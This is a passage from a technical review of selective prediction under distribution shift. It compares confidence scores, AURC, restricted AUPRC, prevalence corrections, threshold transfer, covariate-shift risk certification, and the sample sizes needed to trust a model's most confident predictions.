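The margin's advantage did not carry over to other data. One test used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, mostly from locations that were not in the training data. Adding the new locations raised the average risk in the top 10% from 1.63% to 1.84% for the margin, but barely changed it for softmax confidence (1.45% to 1.38%). Another test predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, about two thirds of them written by new users. The two scores performed almost equally well on this test. When Liang and colleagues added the new users' reviews, the average risk in the top 10% for softmax confidence rose from 1.14% to 1.88%, while AURC rose only from 12.3% to 14.0%. The risk of the most confident predictions therefore grew by a much larger proportion than AURC, although these predictions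 were still right about 98% of the time.

Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs often did badly. One of them, the energy score, adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm. On EVA with unknown classes, its average risk in the top 10% was 27%. On the wildlife photographs, it was 35% even without the new locations. The energy score can be large when two classes are both strong candidates, even though the prediction is then doubtful.

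Distance to the nearest training examples had the opposite pattern on ImageNet. It was mediocre on ordinary photographs, but adding unknown classes hardly affected its top 10%, and it had the best AURC on the combined set. This is some evidence that distance helps when inputs come from new classes, but it is weaker than it looks because Liang and colleagues used the number of neighbors that worked best in their experiments. On the Amazon reviews, the same kind of score had an average risk of 12% in the top 10% before any shift, about ten times that of the other two scores.

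### Does the ranking itself get worse?

Rabanser and Papernot compare a model's accuracy at each coverage $c$ with that of an oracle, the same perfect ranking that excess AURC uses as its reference. They call the difference the selective classification gap, $\Delta(c)$, and prove that five sources of error bound it:

$$\Delta(c)\le\varepsilon_{\text{noise}}(c)+\varepsilon_{\text{model}}(c)+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)+\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}+\varepsilon_{\text{other}}(c)$$

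The first term comes from labels that nobody could predict from the input, and the second from a model too simple for the task. The third is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. The fourth comes from having a limited test set. The last includes imperfect training and distribution shift. For the part due to shift, they give the bound

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}(c)\le\sup_{f}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f]\bigr|$$

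which is the largest difference between a function's average on the training data and its average on the test data, over a whole family of functions. The right-hand side is the same at every coverage. The bound therefore gives no indication of whether a shift damages the confident end of the curve or the other end.

Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on test images with blur, noise and other corruptions at increasing severity. They also tested a cancer detector on Camelyon17 tissue images from a hospital system that had contributed no training data. The accuracy-coverage curve fell further below the oracle's as the corruption grew more severe, and the change of hospital also widened the gap. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and that the classifiers become confidently wrong.

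The oracle makes no errors until coverage reaches the model's overall accuracy, so up to that point the gap between the model and the oracle equals the model's selective risk. A wider gap at low coverage therefore means that confident predictions have become less reliable. Their plots cover the whole range of coverage, but they report no separate number for the low end.

The gap also widens when there are more errors to misplace, so a wider gap does not show that the ranking has become worse. In the two-hospital example, the selective risk of the confident group rose from 1.3% to 20% with no change in AUROC. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, tested EVA on ImageNet alone and then on ImageNet mixed with corrupted images, and their figures separate the two effects. Their results imply that the overall error rate rose from about 11% to about 21%. With the logit margin as the score,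 excess AURC rose from 0.017 to 0.030, but as a fraction of a random ranking's excess AURC it barely changed, from 0.161 to 0.163. Relative to the number of errors, the ranking was about as good on the mix as on the ordinary images.

A weakness of that comparison is that it mixes clean and corrupted images. Corrupted images are harder, so if they get lower confidence as a group, many errors will fall near the bottom of the list for that reason alone. The ranking within the corrupted images could have become worse without changing the result.

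In other cases, the ranking clearly fails. In the study of geospatial imagery described at the start, abstaining no longer improved accuracy once the shift was severe. If the ranking had stayed as good while errors became more common, abstaining should have helped more than before.

Harder questions can have the same effect. Rabanser and Papernot gave multiple-choice exam questions to Gemma 3, a small language model from Google. Excess AURC was 0.107 over all the questions and 0.018 on the easiest quarter, but 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, which they identified by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. The excess AURC of a random ranking never averages more than 0.368, whatever the error rate, so ranking the noisiest quarter by the model's confidence was not much better than ranking it at random. A deployed model would have the same problem if its users began asking questions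 like these, although this experiment did not test shift.

### Scores meant to withstand shift

Heng and Soh start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best way to decide between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the prediction is correct and that it is wrong. If $p_c(x)$ is the distribution of inputs the classifier gets right and $p_w(x)$ the distribution of those it gets wrong, the best confidence score is the likelihood ratio

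$$s(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

For a classifier with accuracy $a$, Bayes' rule turns this ratio into the probability that the prediction is correct:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x)=\frac{s(x)}{s(x)+(1-a)/a}$$

The probability of being right increases with the ratio $s(x)$, so ranking by either gives the same order. The ratio allows for shift in principle, because $p_c$ and $p_w$ can include both familiar and shifted inputs, but nobody knows either distribution.

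Heng and Soh run the classifier on its own training examples and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong. One of their scores measures how much closer a new input is to its nearest neighbors among the correctly classified examples than to its nearest neighbors among the misclassified ones. Another makes the same comparison using the average position and spread of each class. They also add these scores to the logit margin, weighted so that neither dominates.

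They tested the scores on ImageNet and six shifted variants, including sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions. Each shifted test set also contained the ordinary images. The first two rows below are for image classifiers, and the third is for an Amazon review classifier. All figures are AURC, in percent.

| Classifier and test data | Softmax | Logit margin | Best combined score |
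|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, average over seven image test sets | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| EVA, average over four image test sets | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| DistilBERT, shifted Amazon reviews | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

On images, most of the improvement over softmax confidence comes from the logit margin, which needs no training data. Adding the new distance score lowers AURC by a further 12% for CLIP and 6% for EVA. On the reviews, the best score is only 2% better than softmax confidence. The new scores also beat the others on an older network trained only on ImageNet, so the gains don't depend on the huge datasets used to train CLIP and EVA.

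Comparing correct with incorrect examples improves distance scores. With CLIP, ordinary nearest-neighbor distance had an average AURC of 9.8%, worse than softmax confidence, while the version that compares the two groups had 5.9%. This version also needs few labels. On ImageNet, with about one labeled image per class, combining it with the margin did as well as using the margin alone, and with ten times as many images it did better.

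These results all cover the whole curve. Heng and Soh say their scores remain stable at low coverage in their plots, but the tables give no figures for that region. A more basic limitation is that the groups of right and wrong examples come from training data, so they show which regions of the feature space were risky in that data. The method can therefore recognize inputs that resemble old mistakes, but it can't detect when a pattern has stopped being reliable. In the hospital example, almost all the training cases with agreeing cues would be in the "correct" group, so a new patient with agreeing cues would get a high likelihood ratio at the second hospital too.

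*ShiftGuard* tested whether a simpler distance score adds anything to softmax confidence. The score measures how far an image's features inside the network lie from the average for correctly classified examples of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions was 0.923 for softmax confidence and 0.822 for distance. Combining distance with softmax confidence and a closely related score gave 0.881, worse than softmax confidence alone. At a target error rate of 5%, the combination accepted 80.6% of images, compared with 84.8% for the best confidence score, with slightly more errors among them.

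Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no shifted data and tests only one trained network, as the paper acknowledges. Its results concern AUROC and high coverage. They agree with Heng and Soh's finding that plain distance ranks ordinary errors poorly. They don't contradict the evidence from Liang and colleagues that distance can help with unknown classes, because CIFAR-10's test images contain no unknown classes.

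Another approach is to train the model to rank its own answers well. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning during post-training. Most post-training methods reward correct answers or well-calibrated confidence, but this one uses AURC as the objective. The paper reports a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than several other training methods, both on the kind of tasks used in training and on unfamiliar ones.

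AURC is a sensible choice for this purpose because it gives confident errors extra weight. But a model can also improve its AURC by reordering its doubtful answers while its most confident ones stay the same. With EVA, two scores that differed by less than one percentage point in AURC differed by 12 points in the top 10%. A better AURC on unfamiliar tasks is therefore weaker evidence of improvement for a system that answers only a few questions than for one that answers most of them.

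### A shift that continues for months

Most experiments compare one familiar dataset with one shifted dataset, but malware changes continuously, partly because malware developers adapt to the detectors. Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on about 68,000 Android apps from 2021 and tested them on each month's new apps from July 2022 to December 2024. After each month, they updated the detectors using the true labels of 50 to 400 apps, mostly ones the detectors had classified with low confidence. The study covers ten types of detector and four versions of the Transcendent method, with 16 confidence scores in total.

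Herzog and colleagues found that detection got worse over time for every method, however many labels it received. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines precision and recall for malware into one number. The method with the best F1 score never had the best confidence ranking, measured by excess AURC within each month. Choosing a detector by its F1 score therefore doesn't select the one whose confident predictions are most trustworthy.

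Herzog and colleagues preferred excess AURC to a measure based on AUGRC because it gives extra weight to confident errors, which is why Traub and colleagues object to AURC. In malware detection, no analyst will ever review a confident error. The choice mattered little, since the two measures ranked the methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Excess AURC still depends on how many errors a detector makes, and Herzog and colleagues advise reading it together with F1.

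They also simulated abstention, with a threshold aimed at sending 400 apps a month to analysts, about 12% of new apps on average. For most detectors, the F1 score on the apps they still classified was lower than the score without abstention.

F1 can fall even when the error rate improves, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the detectors abstained on the wrong apps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector catches 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Its F1 score is 0.80 and its error rate is 4%. It then abstains on 50 apps, made up of 30 malicious apps it had caught, 2 it had missed, 8 false alarms and 10 harmless apps it had cleared. The error rate among accepted apps falls to 3.2%, but F1 falls to 0.77 because the detector abstained on 30 of its 80 correct detections.

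With every number of labels, abstaining improved the F1 score for all four versions of Transcendent and for a score that compares each app with its nearest labeled neighbors. Both approaches check a prediction against labeled examples instead of relying only on the network's output. This doesn't guarantee success, since CADE also compares apps with labeled classes, and its errors were concentrated among apps it did not rate as unusual.

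Herzog and colleagues repeated part of the study on three other collections of apps. The methods with the better confidence rankings were largely the same, but detection declined only mildly on one collection and not at all on the other two. How quickly a detector gets worse seems to depend heavily on the data, while the relative quality of confidence scores is more stable.

### New targets for T-cell receptors

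The T-cell receptor study mentioned earlier, *Calibrated Abstention for Reliable TCR–pMHC Binding Prediction under Epitope Shift*, tests a more abrupt shift. The model has to predict whether receptors bind to 15 protein fragments that were absent from its training data. When it abstained on the least certain 20% of predictions, its error rate fell from 18.7% to 10.9%, and abstaining on 40% cut it to 5.8%. The first drop implies that about half of the predictions it declined were wrong, so its uncertainty appears to have been very informative.

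The overall error rate is a poor measure of success here because only 4.2% of the test pairs bind. A program that always answered "no binding" would be useless for finding receptors that bind, yet its error rate would be 4.2%, lower than the model's even after abstaining on 40% of the pairs.

Some of the other results are impossible as described. The paper reports that temperature scaling raised AUROC from 0.782 to 0.786, and that the full method, which adds only abstention, raised it to 0.813 with no abstentions. The model has a single output for each pair, and temperature scaling divides that output by a constant, which cannot change the order of the pairs, so AUROC should have stayed at 0.782 in both cases. The paper also cites an article on detecting tumor mutations in CT scans as its reference for temperature scaling.

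Even if the error rates are right, they apply only to coverages of 60% and above. A laboratory that can test only a few dozen receptors needs to know how many of the model's most confident positive predictions are correct. Restricted AUPRC with binding pairs as the positives would address that directly, unlike an error rate at 80% coverage.

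## Can scores be compared across datasets and models, and does a threshold carry over?

Restricted AUPRC depends on the proportion of positives, so scores from datasets with different proportions can't be compared directly. In the T-cell receptor test, where binding pairs are the positives and make up only 4.2% of the data, a score of 0.5 would be about twelve times that of a random ranking. On a test set where half the pairs bind, 0.5 would be no better than chance. Even when two models are tested on the same data, the same recall limit may cover twice as many of one model's predictions as of the other's. The score also doesn't show whether a threshold will carry over, because it is computed by sorting test data with known labels, while a deployed system applies a threshold chosen before the new data arrived.

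### Prevalence

Suppose that a pneumonia detector, at some threshold, flags 20% of patients with pneumonia and 0.2% of other patients. At prevalence $\pi$, its precision is

$$P=\frac{0.2\,\pi}{0.2\,\pi+0.002\,(1-\pi)}$$

This precision is 0.92 at 10% prevalence and 0.50 at 1%. Under label shift, the true and false positive rates stay the same, so a hospital with fewer pneumonia cases gets a lower restricted AUPRC from an equally good ranking. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses this relationship between precision and prevalence to predict how a whole precision-recall curve will move when the class ratio changes.

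Prevalence can have a large effect on precision. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two groups with the same 100 positive cases and the same distribution of scores within each class. Average precision is 0.918 in the group where half the cases are positive and 0.463 in the group where 5% are. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a system that recommends a biopsy only when it is confident that a nodule is malignant. Holding its performance on malignant and benign images fixed, they calculated that 95% of the nodules it recommends for biopsy would be malignant at a prevalence of 70%, but only 29% at a prevalence of 5%.

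There is a simple correction. Junge and Jensen (2019), in *CoCoScore*, mined scientific papers for links between genes, diseases and proteins, using datasets in which between 2.9% and 32.6% of the pairs were positive. To make the AUPRCs comparable, they adjusted every precision to a prevalence of 10%:

$$P_{\text{adj}}=\frac{\frac{a}{b}\,TP}{\frac{a}{b}\,TP+\frac{1-a}{1-b}\,FP}$$

Here $b$ is the prevalence in the dataset, $a$ is the common prevalence, and $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives so far. Among 10,000 patients at 10% prevalence, the pneumonia detector flags 200 people with the disease and 18 without it. Correcting to 1% prevalence changes these counts to 20 and 19.8, for a precision of 0.50. Recall doesn't change, so restricted AUPRC stops at the same positive and only the precisions need replacing. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*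 (2019) similarly multiplies the number of false alarms by a constant to compare a warning system on two intensive-care datasets.

The correction is right only under label shift. If the second hospital's pneumonia cases are also milder, the detector's recall at each threshold will differ there, and adjusting for prevalence can't account for that.

The choice of common prevalence can also reverse a comparison. Suppose models A and B were disease detectors, tested on the same 12 sick and 8 healthy patients, with the same rankings as before. Over the full curve, B leads by 0.82 to 0.79. After correction to a prevalence of 10%, A leads by 0.43 to 0.30, because each healthy patient now counts for many more and B ranked a healthy patient first. At $\rho=0.25$, B falls from 0.64 to 0.13 while A stays at 1.00. The best choice is therefore the prevalence expected in use. A's score of 1.00 at $\rho=0.25$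 is unchanged by any correction because it has no false positives there, but eight healthy patients are too few to show that the score would hold at 1% prevalence, where there are 99 healthy patients for each sick one.

### Unequal depth

When positives are correct predictions, the same recall limit covers a larger share of inputs for a more accurate model. At near-perfect precision, a recall of 0.2 covers about 19% of inputs for a model with 95% accuracy and 10% for one with 50%. This makes the test easier for the less accurate model, which is scored on a smaller share of its predictions, limited to those it ranks as most confident.

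Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 images, and one gets 950 right while the other gets 500 right. Of each model's 200 most confident predictions, the first 100 are correct and the next 100 alternate between wrong and correct. The stronger model gets all the rest right, while the weaker one gets most of them wrong. At $\rho=0.2$, the score covers the first 20% of each model's correct predictions. That is 100 for the weaker model, which scores 1.00, and 190 for the stronger model, which scores 0.91 because 50 errors are ranked among them.

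*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that AUROC and AUPRC can't be used to directly compare how well two models' confidence separates their right predictions from their wrong ones. Different models misclassify different inputs, so each model's confidence is scored against different labels. The metrics can still measure how well one model's confidence separates its own right and wrong predictions. The objection doesn't apply when the labels are the same for every model, such as whether each patient has pneumonia.

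*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* reports AUPRC with errors as the positives and finds that differences between models typically resembled the differences in their classification performance. A model can raise this AUPRC by making more mistakes. With correct predictions as the positives, higher accuracy raises the full AUPRC. But restricted AUPRC covers fewer of the weaker model's predictions, which favors that model, so higher accuracy can raise or lower the restricted score.

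How much this matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know which confidence score ranks better should hold the classifier fixed. A hospital choosing between two complete systems doesn't need to know whether one makes fewer errors among its accepted predictions because of its classifier or its ranking, but it should compare them at the same coverage or the same number of correct predictions. At equal coverage, the two image classifiers tie at every level up to 20%, and the stronger one is better above that.

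Ao and colleagues also argue that models of different accuracy lack a common basis for comparison. They propose the Trust Index, which is a model's accuracy on its most confident predictions when its coverage, the fraction of predictions kept, equals its overall accuracy. At that coverage, precision and recall are equal. A perfect ranking scores 1 whatever the model's accuracy, but models of different accuracy are still scored at different coverages. On ImageNet, SwinTran was the most accurate of seven networks, at 84.4%, but its Trust Index of 0.901 was lower than the 0.906 of ViT, which was 83.3% accurate.

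### Thresholds chosen before a shift

If a shift halves every logit margin, restricted AUPRC stays the same, but a threshold that used to accept 30% of inputs might accept almost none. *CHASE* (2026) takes thresholds meant to give 80% coverage and tests them on simulated conditions absent from training. The thresholds accept a different share of cases there because the scale or spread of the scores has changed. The paper therefore compares methods at a standardized coverage of 80%. An operator can restore coverage in the same way, without labels, by resetting the threshold to accept 80% of the new inputs. Restoring the selective risk is harder, because finding out which accepted predictions are wrong requires labels.

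The thyroid system referred far too many images to a radiologist when Sadib and colleagues froze its thresholds and applied it to 614 images from a second dataset. It referred 84% of them, compared with 31% of the test images from the first dataset. Average precision fell from 0.97 to 0.73, but this overstates how much the ranking worsened, because the share of malignant nodules also fell, from 71.5% to 38.4%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, fell from 0.94 to 0.79, so the ranking did get considerably worse.

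A fixed threshold can also let through too many errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a gate for YOLOv8, a program that locates objects in images. The gate compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. If they don't match, YOLOv8 has probably missed a person, so the gate rejects the image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold on COCO, a dataset of ordinary photographs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and applied it unchanged to six other kinds of images. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in all images and in those the gate accepted.

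| Images | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Average of the six shifted kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the gate cut the miss rate for people by 57%. On the shifted images, it cut the average miss rate by only 7%, and YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people in the images that passed the gate. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and new kinds of images, but its results contradict this.

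Part of the problem was that the ranking got worse, as the AUROC for separating images with missed people from other images fell from 0.93 to 0.80. The threshold was also too lenient. After the shift, YOLOv8 found 34% of the people in accepted images at the fixed threshold, compared with 56% when averaged over all false-alarm rates. A stricter threshold would have rejected more images and left fewer missed people in the accepted ones, but nobody could have chosen it from the COCO photographs alone.

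Some thresholds carry over. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, a threshold that gave a selective risk of 9.4% with 18 video frames gave 9.3% with six. Coverage fell from 64% to 54%, so with less evidence the model abstained more often instead of making more errors. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets thresholds on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, and applies them to FactScore, another benchmark. The error rate stayed broadly in line with the target, especially for strict targets. The thresholds may have carried over because the task stayed the same in both cases.

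### Correcting a threshold for prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, new labels aren't necessary. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that a patient has pneumonia:

$$\frac{q(\text{pneumonia}\mid x)}{q(\text{healthy}\mid x)}=\frac{p(\text{pneumonia}\mid x)}{p(\text{healthy}\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_q/(1-\pi_q)}{\pi_p/(1-\pi_p)}$$

where $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$ are the old and new prevalences. Going from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11. A patient with a 90% probability of pneumonia at the old prevalence has only a 45% probability at the new one. A clinic that wants to act only on probabilities above 90% has to raise its threshold on the old scale to 99%.

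For a list sorted by the probability of pneumonia, this changes the threshold but not the order. If the list contains predictions of both classes, sorted by confidence, the order changes as well. The confidence of a "no pneumonia" prediction rises from 85% to 98%, which moves it above the pneumonia prediction that started at 90%. A model that keeps its old confidence scores will therefore rank its predictions worse than it would with updated scores.

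*A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) applies this kind of correction to abstention, using an older method that adapts the probabilities to the new data even when the new prevalence is unknown. The correction tended to improve several abstention rules. It did not help a rule whose thresholds came from a search on validation data, since those thresholds may not suit a different mix of classes.

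In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) developed classifiers' decision rules on balanced data for 30 medical image tasks, then applied them to data in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Thresholds tuned on the balanced data did not carry over. Recalibrating the probabilities for the new prevalence reduced the average cost of the decisions by 25%, and the method still worked when the prevalence estimate was slightly wrong. Of 53 published papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

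### Guarantees under covariate shift

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee on selective risk does not hold after a shift. Under covariate shift, one can correct for this by weighting each labelled example by how much more common its kind of input has become:

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},\qquad R_q(\tau)\approx\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\ne y_i]\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}$$

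If dark X-rays make up 5% of the labelled data and 20% of the new data, each labelled dark image gets a weight of four. Very large weights make the result depend on a few examples. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but generally biases it. It also notes that a guarantee based on estimated weights has to allow for errors in those weights.

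A guarantee on risk alone can also be empty, because a system can meet it by answering almost nothing. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, point out that earlier methods certify the risk at whatever coverage happens to result. One of these is *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), which controls selective risk under covariate shift. Liu and colleagues add a minimum coverage. Their procedure has to certify that at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted answers are wrong and that the system answers at least a share $\beta$ of the new inputs. It works as follows:

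1. Divide the possible inputs into groups, before looking at the data, and assume that the weight is constant within each group. Estimate the weights by comparing the groups' shares in the labelled old data and the unlabelled new data.
2. For each candidate threshold, give every accepted error a value of $1-\alpha$ and every accepted correct answer a value of $-\alpha$, and take the weighted average. The selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the true average is zero or less. An upper confidence bound on it has to be below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the weights.
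3. Count how many of the unlabelled new inputs the threshold accepts. A lower confidence bound on this share has to be at least $\beta$.
4. Return the threshold with the highest coverage bound among those that pass both tests. If none passes, refuse to certify.

The guarantee requires the probability of an error given the input to stay the same, the weights to stay below a known limit, and the groups to capture the shift. The last assumption is essential. Liu and colleagues prove that if only the limit on the weights is known, there are settings that no valid procedure can reliably certify, however much data it gets, even when the requirement is only 50% risk at 50% coverage and 75% coverage would be feasible. The reason is that the new data might over-represent exactly the inputs that the model gets wrong, in a pattern too fine for any finite sample to reveal.

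In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 with the true weights but in only eight with estimated weights. None of these certificates was false. A simpler method, which treated its estimates as exact, issued certificates in every setting, but its failure rate was significantly above the allowed 5% in 662 of them. The safe procedure needs a lot of data when the weights are estimated. In one setting, it needed 64 times as much as with the true weights to certify every time.

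The data requirement is also harder to meet for a system that answers only a small fraction of its inputs. If the slack (the highest feasible coverage minus the required coverage $\beta$) is a fixed proportion of $\beta$, the number of labelled examples needed grows as $1/\beta$. Certifying 5% coverage then takes roughly ten times as many examples as certifying 50%.

Liu and colleagues also tested a real shift, from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia to NewsQA's questions about news stories. They required at least 60% coverage and at most 10% risk, and tested the language models Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 resamples each. The procedure certified neither model in any resample. The NewsQA labels confirmed that both models fell far short of the requirement. At 10% risk, Llama could answer an estimated 5% of the questions and DeepSeek 21%. Without the labels, the lack of certification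 would have been weak evidence that the requirement was impossible to meet, since the procedure had also failed to certify in hundreds of simulated settings where certification was feasible. The simpler method certified Llama in 99.9% of resamples, and about 28% of the accepted answers were wrong.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) certifies a separate threshold for each kind of data it has labels for. Inputs that match none of these kinds get the stricter of two certified thresholds, one from familiar data and one from data that stand in for a shift. The paper states that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts and reports how often the risk exceeded the target under them.

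### Estimating performance without labels

Weighting can also estimate how well a model performs after a shift, and other methods do this using the model's confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, their average estimates accuracy, and their average over the top $k$ predictions estimates precision at $k$. An operator could therefore estimate restricted AUPRC without labels by using these estimates in place of the true precisions. Shrikumar and colleagues similarly use calibrated probabilities in place of labels to predict how abstaining on particular inputs would change AUROC and other measures.

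Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improve on the simple average with a tool called MOVAL. Classifiers trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single calibration for all classes leaves both errors in place. MOVAL calibrates each class separately on labelled data from before the shift, then combines several confidence scores. It estimates precision, F1 and AUC as well as accuracy. Across 6,572 test settings in six tasks, it reduced estimation error compared with earlier methods by 43% on real-world classification and by more than 50% on image segmentation.

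According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), performance estimation methods commonly assume that only the distribution of inputs has changed, not the probability of each label given the input. This assumption fails in the earlier example of two hospitals. Weighting the first hospital's results to match how often the detector's two cues agree at the second hospital gives an estimated accuracy of 91% for the second hospital, but the true accuracy is 50%. The estimated restricted AUPRC at $\rho=0.25$ is 0.99, and the true value is 0.80.

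More unlabelled data would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that unlabelled inputs can reveal the new input distribution to any precision, but not which of several possible relations between inputs and labels holds. Comparing several models' answers doesn't avoid the problem either. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that scores based on agreement can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong.

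Selective prediction can also leave accepted cases without labels, because radiologists label the X-rays that the model declines but may never review the ones it accepts. When only some of the original cases have labels, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) weights each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of having a label, in addition to the weight for covariate shift. If accepted cases never get labels, their probability of having a label is zero and the weight is undefined. An operator can avoid this by having radiologists label a random sample of accepted cases, which would also reveal a change like the one at the second hospital.

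## How many confident predictions are needed for a trustworthy score?

An operator needs about 300 labelled confident predictions, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a model's confident predictions are wrong, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% are. Restricted AUPRC takes more data to estimate as precisely as a plain error rate, because it gives extra weight to the few highest-ranked predictions.

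### Why the top of the list is noisy

Moving model A's first error from rank 5 to rank 1 would lower its score at $\rho=0.25$ from 1.00 to 0.64, because only three precisions count at this limit and an error at the top lowers all three.

The same thing happens in larger samples. Suppose errors fall at random among the top $N$ predictions, at a rate $e$. The plain error rate measured on those predictions has a variance of $e(1-e)/N$. Restricted AUPRC averages the precisions at successive depths, which all share the predictions at the very top. The precisions at depths $m$ and $n$, with $m<n$, have a covariance of $e(1-e)/n$. Averaging over all pairs of depths gives

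$$\text{Var}(\text{AUPRC@}\rho)\approx\frac{2\,e(1-e)}{N}$$

Restricted AUPRC needs about twice as many predictions as plain precision to reach the same margin of error. When 5% of 1,000 predictions are wrong, its standard error is 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for plain precision.

Urlus, Baak and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise sampling uncertainties on the Precision-Recall curve*, measured the uncertainty at each point of the curve. In their example, a simple two-class problem with 500 test points, the uncertainty in precision was fairly constant over most of the curve but grew sharply at low recall. They compared four ways of calculating this uncertainty. The usual normal approximation gives precision a variance of $TP\cdot FP/(TP+FP)^3$, where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives. This variance is zero when there are no false positives, so the method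 can give zero uncertainty even at low recall, where precision is estimated from the fewest predictions.

They recommend Wilks' method, which asks how well each possible pair of recall and precision explains the observed counts. It keeps every pair for which

$$-2\ln\frac{L(\text{best fit with this recall and precision})}{L(\text{best fit overall})}<5.99$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the counts. These pairs form a 95% confidence region. In simulations the method had close to the right coverage with as few as 10 test records, while the normal approximation became increasingly overconfident below 10,000. For model A's three correct predictions, the region extends down to a precision of 0.37.

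Because of this noise, Urlus and colleagues advise leaving out the low-recall region when using the area under the precision-recall curve to optimize a model, unless the user is interested in that region. Users who act only on the most confident predictions need that region, so they have to collect enough data to measure it reliably.

AURC has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues, who derived its $-\ln c$ weighting of errors, prove that the usual finite-sample estimates are biased but converge to the true value, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. The weights are again hardest to estimate for the most confident predictions. In a sample of 1,000, the weight's mean squared error is about 0.001 for the median prediction and about 1.6 for the most confident one. A larger sample doesn't reduce the error for the most confident prediction, because that prediction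 could belong to the top 0.1% of the population or the top 0.01%. The overall estimate still converges because this one prediction makes up a smaller share of a larger sample.

### When there are no errors

If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent predictions are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

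$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody experienced in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. The rule gives an upper limit on how often a side effect occurs, and treating that limit as the actual frequency can make the effect seem more common than it is. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$.

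The table shows how large a test set has to be for $n$ predictions to fall within a recall limit of 0.25. In the last column, the positives are pneumonia cases and an error is a healthy patient whom the detector flags.

| Predictions scored, all correct | Error rate at most | Test inputs, 60% accuracy | Patients, 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 20 | 240 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 200 | 2,400 |
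| 100 | 3.0% | 667 | 8,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 240,000 |

Model A is in the first row. Its perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 63% among its most confident predictions.

Label errors put a practical limit on these numbers. If 0.1% of the labels for confident predictions are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about three errors in 3,000 predictions, and it will appear to make none only 5% of the time. Some of the confident errors that Traub and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 came from mislabeled images.

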